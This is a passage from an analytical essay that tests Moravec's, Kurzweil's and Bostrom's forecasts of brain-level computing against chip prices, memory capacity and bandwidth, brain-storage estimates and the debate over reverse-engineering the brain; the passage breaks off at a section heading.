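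This slowdown is weak evidence about how fast chips are improving. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that TOP500's organisers blame the slowdown on the AI boom, which has made memory and other components hard for everyone else to buy. Most new hardware goes into AI data centres rather than traditional supercomputers, so the ranking is no longer a good guide to how much computing one organisation can assemble.

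Even before 2022, supercomputers became faster through both better chips and bigger budgets. Bostrom mentions an $85 million supercomputer that the US government ordered from IBM for the year 2000, which was to perform 10¹³ operations per second. Fugaku, in 2020, cost about $1 billion and performed 4 × 10¹⁷. Speed rose 40,000-fold between the two machines, but speed per dollar rose only about 3,400-fold, because Fugaku cost about 12 times as much. Speed therefore doubled about every 16 months, and speed per dollar about every 20 months.

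### What $1,000 buys

Moravec set the threshold at $1,000 because he thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans. Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, thought this was far too strict. A $1,000 "brain" that worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour. She estimated that hardware able to replace a worker paid $50 an hour would be worth about $1 million.

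Based on Grace's prices, the computing power that Moravec estimated would match the brain fell below $100 an hour in about 2009 and cost about $3 an hour in 2015. Machines did not start replacing professionals around 2009. Either Moravec's estimate was too low, or the software wasn't ready.

Moravec lost some confidence in his own date. Grace notes that he wrote in 2009 that a home computer had reached about 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of what he thought it needed to match a brain, and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. He thought costs had fallen more slowly since 1990. Grace saw no sign of this in 2015. Her figure of about $3 for a billion floating-point operations per second was within a factor of three of the trend on his original graph.

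Graphics cards brought Moravec's original forecast within reach. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5080, a consumer card, in January 2025 at $999, and its specifications give about 5.6 × 10¹³ 32-bit floating-point operations per second. Moravec counted instructions instead, but Grace, using a conversion by Sandberg and Bostrom, makes his 10¹⁴ instructions per second equivalent to about 3 × 10¹³ floating-point operations per second, which the card exceeds.

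But a graphics card needs the rest of a computer around it and reaches its full speed only when it performs the same calculation on many numbers at once. Moravec had a general-purpose machine in mind. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for anything else. Neural networks suit graphics cards very well, so his forecast seems to have come true for AI, though not for computing in general.

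### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil's forecasts come from a curve that he fitted to the prices and speeds of twentieth-century calculators and computers:

operations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2026, the inner exponent is 126/100 = 1.26, and 3.4^1.26 is about 4.67. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 17.04, so $1,000 should buy about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The curve passes 2 × 10¹⁶ between 2023 and 2024, which fits his later date. For 2020 it gives only about 10¹⁵, a twentieth of what his earlier date requires, so the "around 2020" forecast is inconsistent with his own model.

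The curve's growth rate rises over time because the year appears in an exponent within an exponent. On the curve, price-performance doubles about every four years in 1900, every 14 months in 2000 and every 10 or 11 months in 2026. A modest error in the fit therefore becomes very large a few decades later.

The RTX 5080 falls short of the curve however one counts its operations, but the shortfall varies enormously:

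| Operation counted | Operations per second for $999 | Shortfall from 2 × 10¹⁶ | Shortfall from the curve for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 9 × 10¹¹ | 23,000 times | 125,000 times |
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 360 times | 2,000 times |
| 4-bit | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 22 times | 120 times |
| 4-bit, including multiplications by zero that the card skips | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 11 times | 60 times |

Kurzweil measured computers in constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2001 was worth about $1,800 in 2025. Adjusting for inflation nearly halves each shortfall, but the card is still well behind what he forecast.

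The 4-bit rows are the closest to the neural-network calculations that Kurzweil counted. Each calculation multiplies a signal by the strength of a connection and adds the result to a total. Chipmakers count this as two operations, so the card handles only half as many connections as the table lists operations. The card performs 4-bit operations only 16 times faster than 32-bit ones, well short of the hundredfold gain Kurzweil expected.

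A defender of Kurzweil could instead divide his requirement by 100 to convert it into ordinary calculations, giving about 2 × 10¹⁴. The card then reaches more than a quarter of the required speed in 32-bit operations. But the defender can't also count 4-bit operations, because dividing by 100 already accounts for simpler arithmetic.

AI data-centre chips are faster but no better value on this measure. The new Lux machine at Oak Ridge has over 4,000 of AMD's MI355X chips and a peak of 4 × 10¹⁹ 4-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). That is about 10¹⁶ per chip. To provide 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000, each chip would have to sell for about $500, but AI chips of this class cost tens of thousands of dollars.

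Kurzweil's forecast failed partly because he chose a high figure for the brain's speed. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and the RTX 5080 performs nearly that many 4-bit operations per second. Nobody knows whether 4-bit arithmetic is precise enough for everything a brain does, although Bostrom put the information in each nerve signal at only five bits. So a $1,000 card may already have about the raw speed of a brain, though it is far slower than Kurzweil predicted.

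His next milestone is further from being met. He expected the average personal computer to equal 1,000 brains by 2029, or 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, more than 20,000 times the card's 4-bit speed.

### How chips kept getting faster

Kurzweil described Moore's law as a double benefit. Every two years twice as many transistors fitted on a chip, and because electrons had less distance to travel, the circuits also ran twice as fast. The second benefit depended on falling voltages. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly:

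power = capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

If engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor k, its capacitance also falls by k and its clock can run k times faster, so its power falls by k². Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip gives off no more heat than before. This worked for about three decades. Around 2005 voltages stopped falling much, because transistors at lower voltages leak too much current when switched off. With the voltage fixed, shrinking transistors and speeding up the clock as before would have multiplied the chip's heat by k², so clock rates levelled off.

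Manufacturers instead put several processors, called cores, on each chip. By June 2008, 56 per cent of the ranked machines used four-core chips, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2008). Roadrunner paired ordinary processors with an advanced version of the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3 games console, and Summit used six graphics processors in each of its 4,356 units. LineShine has nearly 13.8 million cores and a clock speed of 1.55 GHz, lower than that of many desktop computers in 2005.

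Bostrom had expected this change to do little harm, since a brain also works in parallel and many moderately fast processors could simulate one. He was largely right about neural networks, but the change weakens his argument that faster hardware alone would turn a human-level machine into a superhuman one. Doubling a processor's clock rate makes any program run twice as fast, whereas doubling the number of processors helps only with work that can be divided, and the processors have to spend time exchanging data. Extra processors can always run more copies of a mind, but they may not make one mind think much faster.

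Lower precision has been the other main source of speed. Circuits that multiply short numbers are smaller and use less energy, so more of them fit on a chip. The Lux supercomputer has a peak speed of 3.17 × 10¹⁷ operations per second with 64-bit numbers, 2 × 10¹⁹ with 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10¹⁹ with 4-bit numbers. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) gives Lux's measured Linpack speed as 2.2 × 10¹⁷, about 1/180 of the 4-bit peak.

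Machines without special circuits for low-precision arithmetic gain much less speed from it. LineShine uses only general-purpose processors, and Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* reports that it runs a mixed-precision test 3.6 times as fast as Linpack, while the American machines with accelerators run it more than nine times as fast.

Precision can't keep falling, because four bits can be halved only twice before one bit is left. A network with such coarse numbers may need to be larger to perform equally well. The recent growth in AI chips' advertised speed came partly from lowering precision, so anyone who extends that trend is partly extending a one-time gain.

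Engineers have also begun to build upwards, placing stacks of memory chips beside AI processors. Some manufacturers bond processor chips on top of other chips, which shortens the wiring. Bostrom reported in 1998 that the company Irvine Sensors could already stack chips directly on one another. Heat is harder to remove from the middle of a stack, so processors have only a few such layers.

### Whether a new paradigm always takes over

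Kurzweil expected computing to keep growing exponentially as one technology replaced another. He argued that each way of building computers follows an S-shaped curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling off, when another takes over. He counted five so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide and engineers could no longer print finer patterns with light.

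For the sixth, he predicted three-dimensional circuits, and his favourite example was carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. He calculated that one cubic inch of nanotube circuits would match a million brains. In 2008 he also described computing cubes, already being designed, that would have thousands of layers of circuits.

Nanotubes have not replaced silicon in commercial processors. In 2019 engineers at MIT built a working 16-bit processor from carbon nanotubes, with about 14,000 transistors. The largest commercial AI chips have more than 100 billion, all made of silicon. Manufacturers also still print chips with light. At about the time Kurzweil expected that method to reach its limits, they began large-scale production with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength and which Bostrom had listed among the options in 1998.

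Parallel chips and low-precision arithmetic became a major source of gains in computer speed, and Kurzweil's defenders might call them the sixth paradigm. But they are ways of arranging silicon transistors, whereas most of his earlier transitions replaced the switch itself. If any improvement in design counts as a new paradigm, the premise that a new one will always arrive can't fail, and it gives no reason to expect the next improvement on time. The historical evidence is also thin, since four successful transitions don't show that a replacement will always be ready.

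The growth rate is a better test because it doesn't depend on what anyone calls a paradigm. Epoch AI has estimated that the performance per dollar of AI chips, at a fixed precision, improves by about 30 per cent a year, which means it doubles every 2.6 years. Kurzweil reported a doubling every two years between 1950 and 1966 and every year by 2001. Cuts in precision have made AI computing cheaper at a faster rate, but at a fixed precision, price-performance is now growing more slowly than his own figures show for the 1950s. His claim that computing keeps accelerating has not held since he made it.

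### Cheaper computing and more spending

The computing used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster than price-performance. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. By September 2025, Epoch AI had recorded a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 1,600 times as many, a growth rate of a little over four times a year.

Improvements of 30 per cent a year account for less than a fourfold increase over those five years. Developers got the remaining factor of more than 400 by buying more chips, running them for longer and using less precise arithmetic. The trend that matters most for training therefore depends at least as much on companies' willingness to spend as on engineers' success with chips. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil forecast that a few companies would spend so heavily on training single systems.

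The stock of chips has grown quickly too. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, according to ITPro. If price-performance accounts for a factor of 1.3, spending on these chips nearly doubled each year. In November 2026 the largest known AI data centres had computing power equal to 15.8 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, and two sites alone had the equivalent of 2.1 million.

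One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is also Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. By that measure, the known sites have the raw speed of about 16 million brains. Vinge, Moravec and Bostrom all treated the arrival of brain-level hardware as the event to watch for, and by most estimates of the brain's speed, hardware now exceeds that level many times over.

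Faster processors still matter for training because spending can't go on growing as it has. If a company's largest training run costs $500 million and its spending grows 3.4-fold a year, a run five years later would cost more than $200 billion. Once budgets level off, training compute can grow only through better chips or longer runs. If it grows 30 per cent a year, a tenfold increase will take almost nine years, compared with about a year and a half at the pace of 2020 to 2025.

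## Memory and storage

A fast processor is useful only if it has enough data to work on and the data arrives in time. Early forecasters wrote almost entirely about capacity, the number of bytes a machine can hold in working memory. But bandwidth, the number of bytes that move between memory and processor each second, now limits AI systems more in everyday use. Long-term storage, the data that disks and similar devices keep when the power is off, matters mainly for brain scanning.

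### How much a brain holds

Estimates of the brain's memory capacity are usually based on counting synapses. Moravec reasoned that most of the brain's memory lies in its synapses, guessed that each holds one byte, and multiplied by 10¹⁴ synapses to get 100 terabytes (10¹⁴ bytes). AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* gives a range of 10 to 100 terabytes, which a 2012 article described as the common view among computational neuroscientists. AI Impacts' own count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses would give 180 to 320 terabytes at one byte each.

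In 1999 Kurzweil put the brain's memory at about 10¹⁵ bits, or ten bits per synapse. In 2005 he gave two estimates that differ by a factor of 100,000. He reached the higher one, 10¹⁸ bits, by allowing 10⁴ bits for each of 10¹⁴ connections, to cover both the wiring and the chemical state. He based the lower one, 10¹³ bits, on what people know. An expert masters about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge, such as chess positions or word meanings. Kurzweil assumed that this is 1 per cent of everything the expert knows and that each chunk takes about a million bits.

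Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used memory tests to arrive at a far lower figure, about 10⁹ bits. According to Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and nonsense syllables, then took sensitive tests, often multiple choice, minutes or days later. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material showed how much they had retained. They retained close to two bits per second of study whatever the material, which adds up to a little over 10⁹ bits in a lifetime.

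| Estimate | What it counts | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer, 1986 | Information that people can be shown to have learned | 10⁹ | 125 megabytes |
| Kurzweil, 2005, lower figure | Chunks of knowledge | 10¹³ | 1.25 terabytes |
| Moravec, 1998 | Synapses, at one byte each | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 100 terabytes |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Synapses, at about ten bits each | 10¹⁵ | 125 terabytes |
| Kurzweil, 2005, higher figure | Connections with their wiring and chemistry | 10¹⁸ | 125,000 terabytes |

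### What one synapse can store

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues replaced the guess about bits per synapse with a measurement. They used electron-microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps to form new memories. In a few places, a single nerve fibre had made two synapses onto the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses had always received the same signals, so if the brain sets their strength precisely, the two should match. Because a synapse's strength rises with its size, the two strengths could be compared by measuring the synapses in the images.

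The pairs matched closely. Their volumes typically varied by only 8.3 per cent of the mean, while synapses in general varied in volume by a factor of 60. The researchers then calculated how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range:

N = log 60 ÷ log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × z) ≈ 26

Here z is about 1.02, which corresponds to a 69 per cent chance of assigning a synapse to the right size. Twenty-six sizes can store log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the world's total computing, mistakenly reports this as 4.7 distinguishable states, which would store only 2.2 bits.

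Seventeen pairs of synapses from three rats are a small sample, and other brain regions seem to be less precise. A later analysis of the same part of the hippocampus, *Synaptic information storage capacity measured with information theory*, found 4.1 to 4.59 bits per synapse. But *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)* reports five distinct sizes, or two bits, in the neighbouring dentate gyrus. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits across several mammalian brains. The Salk Institute (2024) announced the newer hippocampus result as ten times more storage than scientists had assumed, but Moravec had assumed nearly twice that result in 1998.

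If a synapse stores between 2 and 4.7 bits, AI Impacts' synapse count implies that the brain's synapses could store 45 to 190 terabytes. Moravec's 100 terabytes is therefore still a good estimate of that capacity.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Landauer's figure is about 800,000 times smaller than Moravec's because it measures something different. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that Landauer counted 10 to 14 bits for a remembered image. That is enough to pick the image out from 1,000 to 16,000 others, but far too little to redraw it. His total also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, as Merkle notes, and it can't include anything the brain has from birth.

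Mollica and Piantadosi's own estimate is low for the same reason. They estimate that everything an adult has learned about English amounts to 12.5 million bits. Nearly all of that is word meanings, at 300 bits for each of 40,000 words. Those 300 bits distinguish a word's meaning from other meanings, but they don't include the ability to recognise an accordion by its sound.

Redundancy also explains some of the difference. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* starts with 5 to 10 raw bits per synapse and divides by ten, since the brain probably stores much of its information more than once. The factor of ten is an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual redundancy. Landauer speculated that people can recall facts flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than it needs to store them. If he was right, a machine with only 125 megabytes could hold what a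 person has learned but couldn't use it as a person does.

Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁸ bits is probably too high even for a complete description of the brain's wiring. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) calculates that it takes 46 bytes, or 368 bits, to record a synapse's location, its size and the two neurons it joins. Kurzweil allowed 27 times as much per synapse. The rest would have to be chemical detail, and how much of that matters is as uncertain for memory as it is for speed.

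Whole brain emulation needs an amount of memory near the top of the range, because it has to preserve the individual connections. AI needs only enough memory for a system that performs well, however it stores information. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about 10¹² parameters. At one byte each, they take up one terabyte, a hundredth of Moravec's figure, and the model can answer questions on far more subjects than any one person could. But it lacks many human abilities, so this doesn't prove that a terabyte is enough for a human-level mind.

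### Memory for $1,000

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁵ bits of working memory by 2023. He assumed that the amount of memory a dollar buys would double every 18 months, but since 1998 it had doubled about every 2.7 years on average. In 2023 memory cost roughly $2 to $3 a gigabyte, so $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹² bits, some 300 times less than he forecast. He also expected $1,000 to buy 10¹³ bits, his lower estimate of the brain's memory, by around 2018, when it actually bought about a tenth of that.

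Hard disks came much closer. At 2022 prices, disks that hold 10¹⁵ bits cost about $1,900. But a large disk takes most of a day to read from end to end, while a person can recall a face in about a second.

### One byte for each operation per second

Moravec and Bostrom observed that computers had kept about one byte of memory for each operation per second. Moravec's examples run from the earliest electronic computers, with a few thousand bytes and a few thousand operations per second, to the largest supercomputers of the late 1990s, with a trillion of each. At this ratio, a computer needs roughly one second to run through its memory once. He thought buyers kept the ratio stable by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or on memory. The first Macintosh, with an eighth of a megabyte, seemed very fast but could run only small programs, while a later model with the same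 speed and four megabytes was intolerably slow.

Moravec's estimates for the brain, 10¹⁴ bytes and 10¹⁴ instructions per second, have the same ratio of one byte for each instruction per second. Bostrom concluded from this ratio that memory would not be the obstacle. He estimated that a synapse carries about 100 signals a second and stores about one byte, and probably less than 100. Each byte would then need at least one operation per second, and probably a hundred or more. A computer with one byte for every operation per second would therefore have more than enough memory by the time it was fast enough. He acknowledged that a program that replaced whole groups of neurons might need so much less speed that memory became the larger requirement, but he expected such a program to need less memory too.

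Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, expected personal computers built for neural networks to match the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory in 2019. He expected memory to take longer because Moore's law gives such machines both more computing elements and faster ones, so their total speed doubles twice each time their memory doubles. Both dates were far too early, but he was right that speed would come first.

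AI chips no longer follow the old ratio. AMD's MI355X, the chip in the Lux supercomputer, has 288 gigabytes of memory and performs 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. That is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ bytes for each operation per second, or 1/17,000 of the memory the rule predicts. Bostrom's conclusion reverses on such chips. The table is based on his upper estimate for simulating a brain neuron by neuron, with 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and on the assumption that the simulation reads one byte per signal.

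| Requirement | Brain simulation | One MI355X | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10¹⁷ operations per second | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 20 |
| Capacity | 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 1,700 |
| Bandwidth | 5 × 10¹⁶ bytes per second | 8 × 10¹² | 6,300 |

The bandwidth figure is probably too high. At the top of Cotra's range, 2 × 10¹⁵ signals per second, the simulation would need only 250 chips to provide enough bandwidth. But the signals would arrive at synapses scattered across the memory, and memory chips fetch scattered bytes much more slowly than consecutive ones.

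Moravec had noted an exception to his rule that explains what happened. He wrote that audio and video processors perform many operations per byte because they apply the same steps to a stream of data. Today's AI chips descend from graphics processors and also spend much of their time reusing the same numbers. Their makers spent additional money on speed because that was what their customers' programs could use.

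General-purpose supercomputers have kept more memory, though still well below the rule. Ganapati's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* reports that in 2010 the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha expected a simulation of the human brain to need at least 36.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes. That is less than a tenth of a byte for each operation per second, but about 15 bytes for each synapse in the cortex, since a simulation must track more than synaptic strengths. Oak Ridge's Frontier has about 9 × 10¹⁵ bytes and exceeds both of Modha's figures. By most estimates, national supercomputers have had enough memory for a brain since 2022.

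### The memory wall

A processor needs fast access to memory as well as enough of it. The MI355X reads 8 terabytes a second, so one pass through its 288 gigabytes takes 36 milliseconds. In that time it could perform 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about 625 for every byte it reads. A program that performs fewer operations per byte leaves the processor waiting for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

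Language models run straight into it. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and for every token it has to use all of its active parameters. (Some models switch on only part of themselves for any given token.) Take a model with 10¹¹ active parameters of one byte each. Reading them at 8 terabytes a second allows:

8 × 10¹² bytes per second ÷ 10¹¹ bytes per token = 80 tokens per second

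The arithmetic takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The processor could therefore manage:

5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second ÷ 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token = 25,000 tokens per second

With a single user, the processor is idle more than 99 per cent of the time, so a processor twice as fast would make no difference to that user. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double the rate.

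The main remedy is batching, in which the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to many users' conversations before moving on to the next. Each user still gets at most 80 tokens a second, but about 300 users keep the processor fully busy. Caches, which are small, very fast memories on the processor, hold each portion of the model while the whole batch uses it. They are far too small to hold all 10¹¹ parameters.

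Another kind of cache saves computing but uses up memory. It stores the intermediate results from every earlier token in a conversation, which the model needs to produce the next one. Each conversation has its own results, so the chip must read them separately for each user, even in a batch. Suppose they take 100 kilobytes per token, a plausible figure, though it varies a good deal between models. With conversations of 1,000 tokens, 300 users add only 30 gigabytes, and the chip can produce up to about 18,000 tokens a second in total. With conversations of 100,000 tokens, each user needs 10 gigabytes. Only 18 users then fit in memory alongside the model, and the total falls to about 500 tokens a second, or 2 per cent of what the processor could do. Long conversations are common when AI systems work through large documents or carry out long tasks, so the memory wall most restricts some of the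 most valuable uses.

High-bandwidth memory speeds up the transfer of data between memory and processor. Manufacturers stack memory chips, sometimes a dozen or more, connect them with vertical wires through the silicon and place the stack right beside the processor. Each stack has more than a thousand data connections, far more than an ordinary memory module. The MI355X has eight stacks, each delivering about a terabyte a second. The $999 RTX 5080 graphics card, which uses a cheaper type of memory, reads just under one terabyte a second in total and holds only 16 gigabytes. The card may have about the raw speed of a brain, but it has less than a five-thousandth of the memory that Moravec thought a brain needs.

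The gap is also widening more slowly. With 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's V100 of 2017 could perform about 140 operations for each byte it read. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 could perform about 300, and AMD's MI355X of 2025 about 310. Lower precision also helps because a half-byte parameter takes half as long to read as a one-byte parameter. Developers can divide a model among several chips that all read at once, although the chips then spend some time exchanging results.

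The memory wall matters less for training, because a model in training processes many tokens together and so does many calculations with each parameter it reads. It doesn't hold AI below human speed either, since 80 tokens a second is about 60 words, more than 20 times as fast as people talk. It matters to the Singularity because it could stop machines from thinking faster as processors improve. Bostrom expected a human-level machine to think twice as fast on processors of twice the speed, but one built like today's language models would do so only if memory bandwidth doubled too. Otherwise, faster processors would let the world run more of these machines without speeding up each one.

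### The shortage of 2026

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all high-bandwidth memory and most of the world's ordinary working memory. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. When AI companies' orders rose sharply, the three companies moved production towards high-bandwidth memory, and makers of phones, personal computers and ordinary servers had to compete for the remaining supply.

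SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, to free supplies for larger customers. Contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by more than half in the first quarter of 2026.

In December 2025 Micron expected supplies to stay tight beyond 2026. A new memory plant takes two years or more to build, so a quick recovery would have to come mainly from weaker demand or existing plants. Makers have also been wary of overbuilding because the industry has a long history of gluts after shortages. Memory supply therefore partly determines how fast AI companies can add computing power, which neither Bostrom nor Moravec expected, though none of these constraints is a physical limit on memory.

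### Storing a scanned brain

Scanning a brain takes far more storage than simulating one. To follow individual nerve fibres, microscopes have to record details a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. If each point in the image covers 4 × 4 × 33 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ points, or 1.9 petabytes at one byte each (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Groups at Harvard and Google imaged about a cubic millimetre of human cortex this way and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

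Scaling up their figure gives the requirement for whole brains:

| Sample | Volume | Image data | Cost of disks at $15 a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of cortex | 1 mm³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes | $21,000 |
| Mouse brain | about 500 mm³ | 7 × 10¹⁷ bytes | $10 million |
| Human brain | about 1.5 million mm³ | 2.1 × 10²¹ bytes | $32 billion |

A large research project could store the images of a mouse brain. A single copy of the images of a human brain would not fit on all the hard disks shipped in 2025, which had a total capacity of between 1 and 2 × 10²¹ bytes. The images would still amount to only about 1 per cent of the data that people and machines created in 2024, which *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts at about 1.75 to 2 × 10²³ bytes. Nearly all of that data disappears soon after it is created.

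Hard disks cost about $110 a terabyte in 2009 and about $15 in 2022, so the price halved every four and a half years. At that rate, storing images of the human brain would take about half a century to become as cheap as storing images of the mouse brain was in 2022. If researchers could compress the human images tenfold without losing the fibres, the cost would fall to about $3 billion and the wait would be shorter.

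Finer detail would increase the storage needed. Nowinski points out that some neurons connect through electrical synapses, with a gap of only 2 to 4 nanometres, and that distinguishing them takes a resolution of 1 nanometre. At that resolution, a cubic millimetre would need 10¹⁸ bytes, about 700 times as much as the Harvard and Google images, and a human brain would need about eight times all the data created in 2024. Storage limits alone would make an emulation that depended on seeing every electrical synapse infeasible, unless the scanner discarded most of the image as it went.

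Once traced, the brain's wiring takes very little storage. Nowinski multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and the bytes needed per synapse, then halves the result because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. For 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, a list of which neuron connects to which takes 6 petabytes. Adding the position and size of every synapse brings the total to about 20 petabytes. Across all his assumptions about the numbers of neurons and synapses, his estimates range from 0.14 to 95 petabytes.

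Disks for a 20-petabyte table would cost about $300,000. The images take up 100,000 times as much space, but a project that could trace the wiring as fast as it scanned would never need to store a whole brain's images at once. If it discarded the images, it could not go back to correct tracing mistakes or look for features that nobody had thought important at the time.

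## Brain science as a source of designs for AI

A computer with the speed and memory to match a brain still needs a program. Kurzweil and Bostrom both expected neuroscience to provide one. Researchers would learn how the brain works, and engineers would build machines on the same principles. Kurzweil calls this reverse engineering the brain.

### The argument

Kurzweil's case has five steps:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
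2. The brain is a working example of that software, and people can examine it.
3. Brain scanning improves exponentially, and so does knowledge of the brain.
4. The brain repeats its basic circuits so often that engineers can extract the design without copying every connection.
5. Engineers will therefore be able to write programs that do what each region of the brain does.

In a talk for the website Edge in about 2001, Kurzweil predicted that within 30 years scientists would have a complete map of the brain and mathematical models of all its regions. He called this "a conservative scenario". His best example was a program by Lloyd Watts that imitates part of the human auditory system. It has five parallel pathways based on known types of neuron, and it can locate and identify sounds in real time. Kurzweil reports that such models need about a thousandth of the computing that the neurons they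 replace could in theory perform.

Few people dispute the first two steps. The third wrongly assumes that seeing the brain means understanding it, and Kurzweil also overstated how much scientists could see. In Marketplace's *Ray Kurzweil on the surprising simplicity of the human brain* (2013), he says that scanners can show a living brain forming new connections as it thinks. Microscopes can show this in small patches of a mouse's brain. Scanners that work through a human skull usually blur tens of thousands of neurons or more into each point of the image.

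Bostrom thought engineers might need to know very little about the brain. He cited an experiment on newborn ferrets in which researchers rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species. This suggested to him that the cortex starts out as a general-purpose learning device, with perhaps only two or three learning rules.

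Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that researchers would know enough by about 2012. He based the date on little more than the progress of computational neuroscience, which had barely existed in 1982 and had advanced far in the 15 years since. The ferret experiment is better evidence, but it shows only that a general learning method exists, not what it is.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the third step in a 2011 essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argue that Kurzweil's timetable would require a massive acceleration in brain research, and that science doesn't advance that way. The more deeply researchers study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, an effect Allen and Greaves call the complexity brake. *Existential risk from AI*, an online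 collection of arguments, reproduces the essay's main passages.

The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that the brain's structure is getting harder to understand as researchers learn more about it. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes another passage, which contrasts a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain's structures, each shaped by evolution to do a particular job.

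The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran said in 2008 that evolution improvises like a hacker, and that people can reverse-engineer a design but can't reverse-hack one. A reader on Slashdot (2008) compared the task to tracing cables through a badly tangled network centre.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. He mainly argued that the brain can't be as varied as they suppose, because the instructions for building it have to fit in the genome. If the cortex repeats one circuit hundreds of millions of times, researchers need to work out that circuit only once.

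Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of the brain-research institute Allen founded, stated the objection more precisely in a review of Kurzweil's next book. Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* quotes him as agreeing that data about the brain grow exponentially but saying that understanding grows "sublinearly", which is slower than a steady pace. As evidence, he noted that basic questions about the cortex that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had asked in 1962 were still unanswered 50 years later. Data can grow exponentially while understanding grows slowly. If understanding grows with the logarithm of the data, for instance, doubling the data every year adds only the same amount of understanding each year.

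Kurzweil often pointed to the Human Genome Project, which seemed hopelessly slow at first but finished early. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), replied that the last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first, whereas some problems get harder with every gain. His example was speech recognition, whose accuracy had almost stopped improving. Within a few years, deep neural networks made it much more accurate, but the improvement came from larger networks and more data, not from a better understanding of how people hear.

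Allen and Greaves seem to have been right about neuroscience and too pessimistic about AI. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument and lists three ways to get the software a Singularity needs: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Their conclusion requires all three to fail. They doubted the third because programs of the time, such as IBM's chess and quiz machines, could each do only one thing. Language models now write software, translate and answer questions in most academic subjects, although nobody has the deep understanding of cognition that they thought essential. This doesn't refute Allen and Greaves outright, because they were writing about software that could start a Singularity.

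### The neural code

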